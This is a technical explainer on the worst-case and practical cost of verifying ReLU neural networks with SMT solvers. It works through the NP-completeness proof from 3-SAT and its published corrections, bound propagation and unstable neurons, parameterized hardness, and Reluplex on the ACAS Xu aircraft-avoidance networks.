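# The cost of verifying neural networks with SMT solvers, in the worst case and on benchmarks

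## What a neural network verifier decides, and where the exponential comes from

A neural network computes its outputs from its inputs through layers of simple arithmetic units, using weights set by training on examples. Engineers usually judge a network by running it on test inputs that were not used in training. These tests can reveal errors but cannot rule them out, because even a very large test set leaves nearly all possible inputs untried. Neural network verification tries to rule errors out. A verifier receives a trained network, a region of inputs and a property that the outputs should have. It either proves that the property holds for every input in the region or produces an input that breaks it.

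*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to a 2001 method for networks with a single hidden layer, and dates the first results on non-trivial networks to about 2017. Much of the work since then concerns image classifiers, where the question is whether a slightly altered picture keeps its label, and small control networks, such as prototypes for a collision avoidance system on unmanned aircraft. Every known method that is guaranteed to reach the right answer can take time exponential in the number of neurons, but many individual questions take a second or less.

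### From property to query

Most of this research deals with one activation function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns max(0, z). Each hidden layer of a ReLU network takes the vector v from the previous layer, computes Wv + b with a fixed weight matrix W and a fixed bias vector b, and applies the ReLU to every entry. The output layer usually omits the ReLU. A neuron has two phases. It is active when its input z is positive, and outputs z; it is inactive when z is negative, and outputs 0. At z = 0, both phases give an output of 0.

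The input region is normally a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input coordinate. For a robustness property, the box surrounds one input, say a picture of a handwritten digit, and the perturbation radius sets how much each pixel may change. The property requires the correct label's score to stay above every other label's score. Other properties constrain the outputs directly, such as an aircraft property that requires a certain output to stay below a threshold whenever the other aircraft is distant and much slower. In all these cases, the conditions on inputs and outputs are linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or".

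Verifiers work on the negation of the property. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that VNN-LIB, the usual file format for these problems, can only express queries about whether some input satisfies a list of conditions, so whoever writes the file has to turn "all inputs satisfy the property" into "some input violates the property" by hand. The answer sat means a violating input exists, and unsat means none does, so the property holds.

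An example small enough to solve on paper is the network with one input x, two hidden neurons and the output

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

This is the absolute value of x. Let the region be [−1, 1] and let the property be that y stays below 1.5. In the simple notation that Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, show for the older version of the format, the query takes two lines:

```
(assert (and (<= -1.0 X0) (<= X0 1.0)))
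(assert (>= Y0 1.5))
```

The network is in a separate file. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) defines an instance as a network, a property specification and a timeout, and a benchmark as a set of related instances. The correct answer in the example is unsat, since |x| never exceeds 1 on this region, but a solver has no rule for recognizing the formula as an absolute value.

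### Search over phases, arithmetic for the rest

One way to answer the query is to hand it to an SMT solver. SMT stands for satisfiability modulo theories, and it extends the older Boolean satisfiability problem, which asks whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a logical formula true. In an SMT formula the basic statements may also belong to a theory such as linear arithmetic, for instance x + 2y ≤ 3. A ReLU fits into this language as a choice between two cases. The equation p = ReLU(x) says the same as

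(x ≥ 0 and p = x) or (x ≤ 0 and p = 0).

*A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023) describes how such solvers work. The Boolean part is based on DPLL, a procedure that Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland devised in the early 1960s. It gives a variable a truth value, works out which other values this forces, and goes back to try the other value if it reaches a contradiction. DPLL(T) adds a theory solver, the T. Each true/false choice now stands for some linear constraints, and the theory solver checks whether the constraints chosen so far can all hold together, often using the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. If they can't, the Boolean search has to back up. The theory solver can also find that the current constraints force a further choice, so the search doesn't have to guess it.

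In the example, suppose the solver first makes the left neuron active, which adds x ≥ 0 and ReLU(x) = x. The input of the right neuron is −x, which now cannot be positive, so that neuron outputs 0 and the solver doesn't have to guess its state. Then y = x, which is at most 1, and this contradicts y ≥ 1.5. The solver backs up and makes the left neuron inactive. Now x ≤ 0, so the right neuron outputs −x, and y = −x is again at most 1. Both choices have failed, so the solver returns unsat.

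A case split replaces a problem with two in this way, one with a chosen ReLU active and one with it inactive. Duong and colleagues trace a slightly larger run, on a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons, that also needs only one split. When the chosen neuron is inactive, an upper bound on the output settles the case immediately. When it is active, the bounds force the other neuron to be active too, and a linear-programming solver finds the constraints contradictory. The verifier therefore doesn't have to list all four combinations of active and inactive neurons.

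### Why the worst case has 2^n parts

After enough case splits, every neuron has a fixed phase and all the constraints are linear. An active neuron contributes the equation "output equals input" and the condition that its input is at least 0. An inactive one contributes "output equals 0" and the condition that its input is at most 0. Together with the layers' weights, the box and the negated property, these form a linear program, which is a set of linear inequalities. Efficient algorithms can find a solution or show that none exists, even for very large systems, so a single linear program is rarely the obstacle.

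With n neurons whose phase is open, there are 2^n combinations of phases, and a solver that tries them all must solve 2^n linear programs. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) give this count for the straightforward encoding in *Reluplex*, which introduced the solver of that name. They add that they and others saw the blow-up in practice, so the encoding works only for very small networks. The aircraft networks in their study have 300 ReLUs each. If all 300 are open, there are about 2 × 10^90 combinations, and a machine that solved a billion linear programs per second would need more than 10^73 years to try them all.

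That figure is an upper limit, and the actual number can be much lower. The example has four combinations of phases, but "both active" and "both inactive" occur only at the single point x = 0. More generally, when a network has a single input, each neuron in its first hidden layer changes phase at one point at most, so n of them cut the input interval into at most n + 1 pieces, compared with 2^n possible combinations. With more inputs and more layers, the number of pieces can grow much faster. The solver also needs time to determine which combinations are empty.

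### Bounds, and neurons that need no split

The cheapest way of avoiding splits is to compute limits on what each neuron can do. Interval arithmetic does this layer by layer. To get the upper limit of a neuron's input, it takes the upper limits of the previous layer wherever the weight is positive and the lower limits wherever the weight is negative, and for the lower limit it does the reverse. This is the simplest form of bound propagation. On the example it runs as follows:

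- x lies in [−1, 1], and so does −x.
- ReLU(x) therefore lies in [0, 1], and so does ReLU(−x).
- Their sum y lies in [0, 2].

The true range is [0, 1]. Interval arithmetic ignores that both terms depend on the same x, so it allows both to be 1 at once. Since 1.5 is below 2, the bound neither proves nor disproves the property. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "false alarm" for a violation that a simplified model of the network allows but the real network cannot produce.

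A single split fixes this. For x in [0, 1], the second term is 0 and the interval bound gives y ≤ 1. For x in [−1, 0], the first term is 0 and the bound is again 1. Both bounds rule out 1.5, which proves unsat. Branch and bound is the method that repeats these two steps, bounding a problem and splitting it if the bound does not settle it. Bunel and colleagues show that Reluplex and another early SMT-based verifier are special cases of branch and bound. They also distinguish splitting on a neuron's phase from cutting the input box into smaller boxes. In this example the two are the same, because the sign of x determines both phases. The triangle relaxation, a tighter set of linear constraints for each ReLU, makes even this split unnecessary because it gives y ≤ 1 on the whole interval.

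A satisfiable query takes different work, because the solver has to find only one input that satisfies it. Katz and colleagues ask whether an input between 0 and 1 can make the same small network produce an output between 0.5 and 1. Their solver starts from a trial assignment, repairs the violated constraints one at a time, and reaches x = 0.5 without splitting.

Bounds also identify neurons that never need a split. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, call a ReLU stably active if the lower limit of its input is at least 0, stably inactive if the upper limit is at most 0, and unstable otherwise. A stable neuron is linear on the region, so only unstable ones count towards the exponent. In the example, both neurons are unstable on [−1, 1]. On [0.2, 1] the first is stably active and the second stably inactive, and interval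 arithmetic gives y ≤ 1, so no search is needed. Network size alone is therefore a poor guide to how hard a query is, because the region also matters. Bunel and colleagues similarly note that the difficulty of a robustness property depends on the perturbation radius as well as the network.

The number of unstable neurons depends on the bounding method too, because a verifier can only treat as stable what it has proved stable. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, give a small illustration. Take an input z in [0, 1] and two neurons that receive z + 2 and −z + 2. Their sum is always 4, but plain interval arithmetic places it between 3 and 5. Both neurons are stably active here, so an improved method can treat them as linear and cancel the z. (In the absolute-value example this is not possible before the split,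 since neither neuron is stable.) The same authors counted unstable neurons in a network for handwritten digits with three ReLU layers, at a perturbation radius of 0.1 and averaged over test images:

| Bounding method | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower bounds of an exact verifier | 61.14 | 185.30 | 31.73 |
| Improved interval arithmetic | 61.14 | 185.96 | 43.40 |
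| Plain interval arithmetic | 61.14 | 188.44 | 69.96 |

The method makes no difference in the first layer because, as Tjeng and colleagues explain, the input coordinates vary independently, so interval arithmetic already gives the best possible bounds. Its errors build up with depth, and by the third layer interval arithmetic leaves more than twice as many neurons undecided as the exact verifier does.

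Xiao and colleagues expect a network with 1,000 ReLUs, 100 of them unstable, to be much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs that are all unstable. They also trained two digit classifiers in the same way, except that the training of one included a term that rewards stability. That network had 16% as many unstable neurons as the other and took 1/65 as long to verify, but its test accuracy was one percentage point lower. This is strong evidence that the number of unstable neurons affects verification time, but it doesn't fully determine it. In a separate experiment, they set very small weights to zero, and the average solving time fell from 22 to 12 seconds even though the average number of unstable neurons barely changed (505.3 before, 502.7 after). They also report that some queries with few unstable neurons took a long time, and they leave the reason as an open question.

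### Complete and incomplete verifiers

A verifier that stops after the first round of bounds is fast but often answers "unknown". Tjeng and colleagues call such verifiers incomplete. These verifiers work with a set of outputs larger than the true one, so they can certify only some of the robust inputs. Interval arithmetic on its own is incomplete, and *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) describes how adding a branching step makes it complete. Incomplete verifiers remain in use because they scale to much larger networks, as *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) notes.

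A complete verifier would answer every instance correctly, given unlimited time and exact arithmetic. A method that splits on phases can do this because the network has finitely many neurons, so the splitting ends, and fixing every phase leaves a linear program that describes the network exactly. The method needs a linear-programming solver or something equally precise for this final step, because interval arithmetic can lose dependencies between neurons even when every phase is fixed.

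Neither condition holds in practice. Roy and colleagues observe that networks normally run in finite-precision arithmetic, while solvers often treat them as functions on the real numbers. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards against rounding error do not guarantee soundness, so the solver could declare a false property proved. Every instance also has a time limit. Tjeng and colleagues note that under a time limit a complete verifier, like an incomplete one, resolves only a fraction of its queries. Unlike an incomplete verifier, it can answer more of them if given more time.

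### What "worst case" refers to

Neural network verification is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has evidence that one can check quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Verification is in NP because one can check a sat answer by running the network once on the violating input. Nobody knows of evidence for unsat that is always short, and the proof may have to account for every part of a very large search.

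A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every other problem in NP can be translated into it quickly. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete by translating 3-SAT, a standard problem about logical clauses, into it. A fast method for every verification query would therefore give fast methods for thousands of scheduling, routing and logic problems for which nobody has found one. Most researchers believe that no such method exists, but this is a conjecture, and NP-completeness does not by itself prove that exponential time is necessary.

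A method's worst-case running time for a given problem size is the longest it takes on any instance of that size. Complexity theory concerns how this maximum grows as the size increases without limit. So we can't infer from NP-completeness how long a particular network will take to verify, or how often hard instances arise in practice. Duong and colleagues point to SAT and SMT solvers, which handle many large industrial problems despite the same exponential worst case.

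The work needed to verify one instance is a different quantity, and it is defined only for a particular solver. For example, Tjeng and colleagues checked a digit classifier at a perturbation radius of 0.1, first with their full verifier and then with one feature removed, so that it computed its bounds over all valid images instead of only those near the given one. The average solving time rose from 0.08 to 56.47 seconds and the average number of search nodes from 1.91 to about 650, although the network, the images and the correct answers were the same.

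An average over a benchmark also depends on who chose the instances and where they set the time limit. In Tjeng and colleagues' run with all features on, the mean was 1.91 search nodes but the median was 0, so at least half of the images needed no search and the rest accounted for the whole average. On the slowest network that Xiao and colleagues tested, the verifier averaged 2,970 seconds per image over 100 images, with a limit of one hour for each. It proved 19 robust, showed that 4 were not, and ran out of time on the other 77. Those 77 hours contribute about 2,770 seconds to the average, so the average mostly reflects the time limit. How long the 77 images would have taken without the limit is unknown.

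## The proof that verification is NP-complete

Katz and colleagues prove the theorem in an appendix to the Reluplex paper. Most of the proof is the translation from 3-SAT, which establishes NP-hardness. The rest shows that verification is in NP.

A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses over true/false variables. Each clause joins three literals with "or" (written ∨), and a literal is a variable x or its negation ¬x. The formula is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. The reduction must translate the formula into a network and a property whose query is sat exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

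### Clauses as neurons

The network gets one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For the moment, suppose that the inputs can take only these two values. Katz and colleagues build the rest from small pieces that they call gadgets:

- **Negation:** ¬x becomes 1 − x.
- **Clause:** a clause with literals q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)).
- **Conjunction:** the output y is the sum of all m clause gadgets, and the query requires y = m.

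If all three literals are 0, the clause gadget gives 1 − ReLU(1) = 0. If exactly one is 1, it gives 1 − ReLU(0) = 1. If two or three are 1, the input of the ReLU is negative, so the result is still 1. A plain sum of the literals would give 2 or 3 in those cases, and the excess could make up for a false clause when the clause outputs are added.

An example is the formula (x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ ¬x₃), where ∧ means "and". On the input (1, 0, 0), the literals of the first clause add up to 1, and those of the second to 0 + 0 + 1 = 1. Both gadgets output 1, so y = 2 and the query is sat. On (1, 0, 1), the second clause has only false literals, so y = 1.

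### Inputs between 0 and 1

Actual networks take real-valued inputs, which breaks the construction. The formula containing all eight possible clauses over three variables, from (x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃) to (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃), is unsatisfiable because every assignment makes exactly one clause false. On each 0/1 input, the network therefore outputs 7. But on the input (1/2, 1/2, 1/2), every literal equals 1/2, so every clause adds up to 3/2 and every clause gadget outputs 1. The total is 8, so the query is sat.

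Setting every input to 1/2 satisfies the clause gadgets of any 3-SAT formula, not only the one with these eight clauses, so if the reduction stopped here, the answer would always be sat. The property can't restrict each input to 0 or 1, because a list of linear inequalities that allows both values also allows every value between them.

Katz and colleagues therefore add a gadget for each input that should force it close to 0 or 1. It computes

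ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε)

for a very small ε, and the query requires the result to lie between 0 and ε. They state that, for x in [0, 1], this holds only if x is at most ε or at least 1 − ε. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, point out that the statement is wrong. At x = 2ε both ReLUs output 0, and 0 lies in the permitted range. In fact every x in [0, 1] passes whenever ε is at most 1/2, so the gadget excludes nothing.

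Their replacement computes

z = ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2,

and the query requires z = 0. The two ReLUs together give the distance of x from 1/2 (this is the absolute-value network of the previous section, shifted by one half). So z is 0 exactly when that distance is 1/2, which happens only at x = 0 and x = 1. For the eight-clause formula, with ε = 0.05 in the original gadget, the values come out as follows:

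| All three inputs set to | Sum of clause gadgets | Original forcing gadget (0 to 0.05 allowed) | Repaired forcing gadget (only 0 allowed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 8 | 0 | −1/3 |
| 1/2 | 8 | 0 | −1/2 |

In the original version, y only has to lie between 8(1 − ε) = 7.6 and 8, so the inputs 1/3 and 1/2 meet every condition and the unsatisfiable formula becomes a satisfiable query. The repaired gadget rejects both inputs. Sälzer and Lange mention that Katz and colleagues fixed the gadget slightly differently in a later, extended version of their paper. One way to fix it is to keep the original expression and require its value to be at least ε/2, which for small ε leaves only inputs within ε/2 of 0 or 1.

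### The two directions

The proof uses the repaired gadget. Let the formula have n variables and m clauses. The network has n inputs, an output y for the clauses and an output zᵢ for each forcing gadget. The query puts no limits on the inputs and requires y = m and every zᵢ = 0.

Suppose first that the formula is satisfiable, and set each input to 1 or 0 according to a satisfying assignment. Then every zᵢ is 0. Every clause has a true literal, so every clause gadget outputs 1 and y = m. The query is therefore sat.

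Now suppose the query is sat. Since every zᵢ is 0, every input is 0 or 1. Each clause gadget subtracts a ReLU from 1, so its output is at most 1, and the m outputs sum to m only if each is exactly 1. On 0/1 inputs, a gadget outputs 1 only when its clause has a true literal. Reading 1 as true and 0 as false therefore gives an assignment that satisfies the formula.

The gadgets use 2n + m ReLUs, and a program can construct the network in one pass over the formula. Some signals reach the output in fewer steps than others, so a strictly layered network needs extra nodes that pass a value on unchanged. Two ReLUs can do this because v = ReLU(v) − ReLU(−v), so the result also holds for networks whose hidden layers contain only ReLUs.

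### Membership in NP

For membership, Katz and colleagues use a violating input as the evidence. Sälzer and Lange found a gap here too. Running the network on that input is quick relative to the input's length as written down, but NP requires evidence whose length is polynomial in the size of the query. The original proof gives no reason why a violating input with so few digits should exist. (The extended version fixed the forcing gadget but left this gap open.)

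Sälzer and Lange use different evidence, one bit per ReLU that records its phase (active or inactive). Fixing the phases leaves a linear program, which takes polynomial time to solve. Any solution of this program is a violating input, and any violating input determines phases for which the program has a solution.

This also repairs the original proof, which was incomplete although the theorem was correct. The revised journal version of *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) uses the standard fact that if a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one whose length is polynomial in that of the program. Every sat query therefore has a violating input of polynomial length, and running the network on that input is a valid way to check the answer.

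The argument also implies that verification takes time polynomial in the size of the query if the number of ReLUs stays below some constant k, because a verifier can try all 2^k combinations of phases.

### Hardness for very simple networks

One might hope that the problem becomes easy for shallow networks. It does not. Sälzer and Lange prove that verification is NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output, with inputs in [0, 1] and a property that only compares individual inputs and the output with constants. They merge all gadgets into one expression:

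y = Σ [ReLU(1/2 − xᵢ) + ReLU(xᵢ − 1/2)] − Σ ReLU(1 − (sum of the clause's literals)).

The first sum runs over the n variables and the second over the m clauses. The query requires y = n/2. Each variable contributes at most 1/2, which it reaches only when its input is 0 or 1, and the clauses can only subtract from the total. So y reaches n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and no clause is false. For the eight-clause formula, n/2 is 3/2. When every input is 0 or 1, the variables contribute 3/2 and the one false clause subtracts 1, so y is 1/2. At (1/2, 1/2, 1/2), no clause subtracts anything, but the variables contribute 0, so y is 0.

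In another variant, Sälzer and Lange remove the ReLUs from the clauses. On 0/1 inputs, a clause is true exactly when its literals add up to at least 1. This is a linear inequality, so it can go directly into the property. The only ReLUs left are the two per variable in the forcing gadgets. Since the rest is linear arithmetic, the difficulty comes entirely from having to choose between 0 and 1.

The problem remains NP-hard even if the network's weights and biases all come from {−c, 0, d}, for any positive rational numbers c and d. Simplifying the property doesn't make the problem easy either. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) shows how to build any combination of linear conditions joined by "and", "or" and "not" into the network, so that the property to check is only whether one output can reach 0 or more. For example,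 a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0 both hold exactly when −ReLU(−a) − ReLU(−b) ≥ 0. The new network has one extra input, and its size is proportional to the combined size of the old network and the property.

Sälzer and Lange conclude that researchers are unlikely to find practically relevant classes of networks that can be verified in polynomial time. This seems right for classes defined by depth, output size or permitted weights, since ordinary networks easily meet the requirements of the proofs. The proofs don't establish whether trained networks are easier to verify than the worst networks of the same shape.

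### From NP-complete to exponential time

If P differs from NP, meaning that some problems in NP have no polynomial-time algorithm, then verification has no polynomial-time algorithm either. The number of steps it requires could still grow much more slowly than exponentially. For example, an algorithm that took n^(log₂ n) steps would not be polynomial, but for n = 300 it would need about 10^20 steps, while one that took 2^n steps would need about 10^90.

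Excluding such algorithms requires a stronger assumption, usually the exponential time hypothesis, which Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 2001. It states that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in 2^o(n) time, where o(n) stands for any exponent that grows more slowly than n, such as √n. The hypothesis implies that P differs from NP, but the converse is not known, and nobody has proved either statement.

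Sälzer and Lange's variant, which uses ReLUs only in the forcing gadgets, turns a 3-SAT formula with n variables into a network with k = 2n ReLUs, however many clauses the formula has. A verifier that ran in 2^o(k) time, up to a factor polynomial in the size of the query, would therefore solve 3-SAT in 2^o(n) time, which the exponential time hypothesis rules out. So under the hypothesis, the worst-case exponent has to grow in proportion to the number of ReLUs, and trying all 2^k combinations of phases is optimal up to a constant factor in the exponent.

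That constant can determine whether a method is practical. A method that needed to solve 2^(k/10) linear programs would still be exponential, and the hypothesis does not rule it out. With 300 ReLUs, it would solve about a billion linear programs, which the imaginary machine of the previous section could do in a second.

### Approximate answers

An approximate answer might take less computation. For a robustness property, the natural quantity to approximate is the minimum adversarial distortion r₀, the size of the smallest change to an input that changes the network's label. A verifier that can't find r₀ may still certify a smaller radius r within which the label never changes, and the ratio r₀/r measures how far r falls short of r₀.

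*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng et al., 2018) proves that even approximating the smallest adversarial change is hard when the size of a change is the sum of the absolute changes to all input coordinates (the ℓ₁ norm). Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm achieves an approximation ratio of (1 − o(1)) ln n for networks with n neurons, where o(1) is a term that shrinks to 0 as n grows. Under the exponential time hypothesis, no algorithm achieves this ratio in 2^(o(n^c)) time either, for some fixed c between 0 and 1.

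The theorem concerns the ℓ₁ norm, while most of the benchmarks use boxes, which limit each coordinate separately. The factor ln n is also small, about 5.7 for 300 neurons and 13.8 for a million, so the theorem does not rule out a fast algorithm that guarantees a larger ratio. Nor does it rule out the incomplete verifiers already in use, which certify a correct radius r but do not guarantee how close it is to r₀.

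Other versions of the problem that allow for error are also hard. Isac and colleagues cite a proof that finding a network's largest output to within a tolerance ε is NP-complete, for ReLU and for many smooth activations. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that approximating the maximum of a ReLU network within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard.

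### Few inputs

The reduction from 3-SAT needs one input per variable, so its hard instances have many inputs. Networks for control tasks often have only a few. The reduction does not show whether verification becomes easy when the number of inputs, d, is small.

In one sense it does. With one hidden layer, each neuron changes phase along a hyperplane (a line if d = 2, a plane if d = 3), and n hyperplanes cut d-dimensional space into at most about n^d pieces. Each further layer can cut every piece into about n^d smaller ones. Froese and colleagues describe an algorithm that lists all pieces, layer by layer, and solves linear programs on each. For networks with ℓ layers, of which ℓ − 1 are hidden, and at most n neurons per layer, it takes

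n^((ℓ−1)d) · poly(N)

time, where N is the length of the whole query and poly(N) is some polynomial in it. For fixed d and ℓ this is polynomial. But the degree is (ℓ − 1)d, and the aircraft networks of the Reluplex study have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, so the first factor is 50^30, or about 10^51. This is far below the 10^90 combinations of phases and just as useless.

A better algorithm would keep d out of the exponent of n, with a running time such as 2^d · n³. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable in d if some algorithm solves it in time g(d) times a fixed polynomial in n, where g can be any function. The classes W[1], W[2] and so on contain problems that probably have no such algorithm. Froese and colleagues study whether a network has any input x with f(x) > 0, which is a verification query without limits on the input. They prove that for every ℓ ≥ 2, this problem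 is W[ℓ − 1]-hard with respect to d, meaning at least as hard as every problem in that class. Under the exponential time hypothesis, and for any fixed number of layers, the running time must grow as n^Ω(d), with an exponent at least proportional to d. Simply enumerating the pieces is therefore close to the best possible in the worst case.

Froese and colleagues replace 3-SAT with a graph problem in their proof. Given a graph whose nodes have k colours, the task is to pick one node of each colour so that an edge joins every two of them. The network has only one input per colour, however large the graph, and that input's value encodes the chosen node. They number the nodes with integers chosen so that no two pairs have the same sum. The sum of two inputs then identifies the pair of nodes, which lets the network recognize edges. The network's maximum output is k + k(k − 1)/2 if a valid choice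 exists and at least 1 less if none does. With three colours, for example, it is either 6 or at most 5.

Depth is a separate source of hardness. With one input and one hidden layer, the query is easy because the network has few linear pieces. Froese and colleagues show that the query is NP-hard even with a single input if the number of layers is unlimited.

The latest version of their paper, from September 2026, also covers the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a network can magnify a change to its input. A small value would certify robustness without any search, but even approximating the constant is NP-hard for networks with at least three layers. They also list three independent papers from 2026 which prove that computing it exactly is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs for a range of norms. For input-convex networks, a restricted class, however, the constant for the ℓ₁ norm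 can be computed in polynomial time.

### Smooth activations and finite precision

All of this concerns ReLUs, whose two phases let us split verification into a finite list of linear programs. A smooth function such as the sigmoid, e^x/(e^x + 1), has no phases and so gives no such list, and it is unclear whether any algorithm for it always terminates with the right answer.

Isac and colleagues prove that verification of networks with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU activations is decidable if and only if the answer to an open question in logic is yes. The logician Alfred Tarski asked in the 1950s whether an algorithm can decide which statements about real numbers are true when the statements use addition, multiplication, comparison and the exponential function. NLReLU is the function ln(ReLU(x) + 1).

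One direction is simple. To express that y is the sigmoid of x, one writes (e^x + 1) · y = e^x, and similar equations cover the other functions, so an algorithm for Tarski's problem would also settle every verification query. In the other direction, one has to recover multiplication and exponentials from a network that can only add, multiply by constants and apply its activations. Isac and colleagues first construct the logarithm. For x between 0 and 1,

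sigmoid⁻¹(x) − 2 · tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x) = ln x,

because the terms ln(1 − x) and ln(1 + x) cancel. Logarithms then give products, since ln(ab) = ln a + ln b, and exponentials, since they are the inverse.

The construction depends on NLReLU, which Isac and colleagues acknowledge is rare in practice. For networks with only sigmoid or tanh, they prove just the simple direction, so verifying those networks may be decidable even if Tarski's problem is not. According to earlier work they cite, verification is decidable for sigmoidal networks with one hidden layer. ReLU networks, by contrast, are known to have a complete verification method.

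Computers use finite precision instead of real numbers, which may make verification harder. Isac and colleagues cite a result that verification is PSPACE-hard for quantized networks, which compute with short integers, when the properties are about individual bits. PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. It contains NP and is probably larger.

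### Formula networks and trained networks

The hard instances in these proofs are untrained networks constructed from a formula or a graph.

In the repaired reduction, with every input in [0, 1], both neurons of every forcing gadget are unstable. The triangle relaxation bounds a ReLU from above by the straight line between its values at the two ends of the interval, so ReLU(1/2 − x) can be as large as (1 − x)/2 and ReLU(x − 1/2) as large as x/2. These bounds sum to 1/2 for every x, so the forcing gadget can output 0 everywhere in the relaxed problem. The input with all coordinates at 1/2 is then always a solution, so the relaxation can't refute any formula before the first split.

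Each split on a forcing neuron sets one variable to true or false. If the verifier makes ReLU(x − 1/2) active, the other neuron outputs 0 and the condition z = 0 becomes x = 1. If it makes the neuron inactive, the condition becomes x = 0. The verifier therefore searches through truth assignments, as a SAT solver does. For the eight-clause formula, it splits on x₁ and then on x₂, which gives four branches. In each branch, two of the remaining clauses require x₃ ≥ 1 and 1 − x₃ ≥ 1, so the linear program is infeasible. The verifier thus proves unsat with three splits and four linear programs, although the 14 ReLUs have 16,384 combinations of phases.

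The same network is trivial to verify on a smaller region. If every input lies in [0, 0.1], as in a robustness property around (0, 0, 0), one neuron in each forcing gadget is stably active and the other is stably inactive, so z = 0 forces x = 0 without any search. The hardness proofs need a region large enough for each input to be either 0 or 1, whereas robustness queries on trained networks use small boxes.

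Verification is NP-complete when the network can grow, but queries about one fixed network form a polynomial-time problem. The fixed-network result follows from a by-product of Sälzer and Lange's work, because the number of ReLUs stays constant. The constant factor in the running time can still be as large as 2^300 for an aircraft network.

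## Reluplex on the ACAS Xu aircraft networks

Large commercial aircraft worldwide must carry a system that warns of nearby traffic and advises the pilots how to avoid it. ACAS X is a newer generation of such systems, and ACAS Xu is its variant for unmanned aircraft. Its developers worked out the best manoeuvre for every situation in advance and stored the results in a table of more than 2 GB. Because certified aircraft hardware may not have that much memory, researchers trained 45 neural networks to reproduce the table. Together, the networks need less than 3 MB.

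Seven quantities describe an encounter:

- the distance ρ to the other aircraft, the intruder
- the direction θ in which the intruder lies, relative to the aircraft's own heading
- the intruder's heading ψ, relative to the aircraft's own heading
- the aircraft's own speed
- the intruder's speed
- the time τ until the two aircraft lose vertical separation
- the previous advice

The developers fixed τ at nine values between 0 and 100 seconds and used one network for each combination of τ and the five possible values of the previous advice, for a total of 45 networks. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs and has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second) and a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second). The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

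Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but the verification tools of the time could not supply a proof. According to Katz and colleagues, those tools had handled only very small networks, such as ones with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons.

### Two of the ten properties

Katz and colleagues wrote down ten properties that the networks should have. Property 1 concerns an intruder that is far away and much slower, for which the score of "clear of conflict" must be at most 1500. The region is

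ρ ≥ 55,947.691 feet, own speed ≥ 1145 feet per second, intruder's speed ≤ 60 feet per second,

and both angles are free. The query asks for an input in this region with a score above 1500.

Property 3 concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and approaching. The network must not advise "clear of conflict" if

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, own speed ≥ 980, intruder's speed ≥ 960,

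with angles in radians. A violation is an input for which "clear of conflict" has the lowest score, which means four inequalities that must all hold, one for each of the other scores. Property 5 works the other way round. It requires "strong right" to have the lowest score when a nearby intruder approaches from the left, so a violation needs only one of the other four scores to be lower. Reluplex itself handles constraints joined by "and", and leaves alternatives like these to the Boolean part of the SMT solver.

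### Simplex with temporarily broken ReLUs

Reluplex extends the simplex method, which keeps a lower limit, an upper limit and a trial value for every variable, together with a set of linear equations called the tableau. Each equation expresses one variable, called basic, in terms of non-basic variables. When the solver changes the value of a non-basic variable, it recalculates the basic ones so that the equations always hold, but values may temporarily fall outside their limits.

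If a non-basic variable is outside its limits, the solver updates its value. If a basic variable is outside its limits, the solver searches that variable's equation for a non-basic variable that can change in the needed direction without leaving its own limits. It rearranges the equation to swap the two variables' roles, which is called a pivot, and can then update the variable that was outside its limits. If the equation has no such non-basic variable, the constraints contradict each other and the answer is unsat. If every value is within its limits, the solver has found a solution.

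The tableau can hold a network's weights and biases but not its ReLUs, so Reluplex gives each neuron two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and keeps a separate list of these pairs. A pair may temporarily violate output = ReLU(input), just as a variable may violate its limits. To repair a pair, the solver changes either variable to match the other. It can only change a non-basic variable, so if both are basic, it has to pivot one first.

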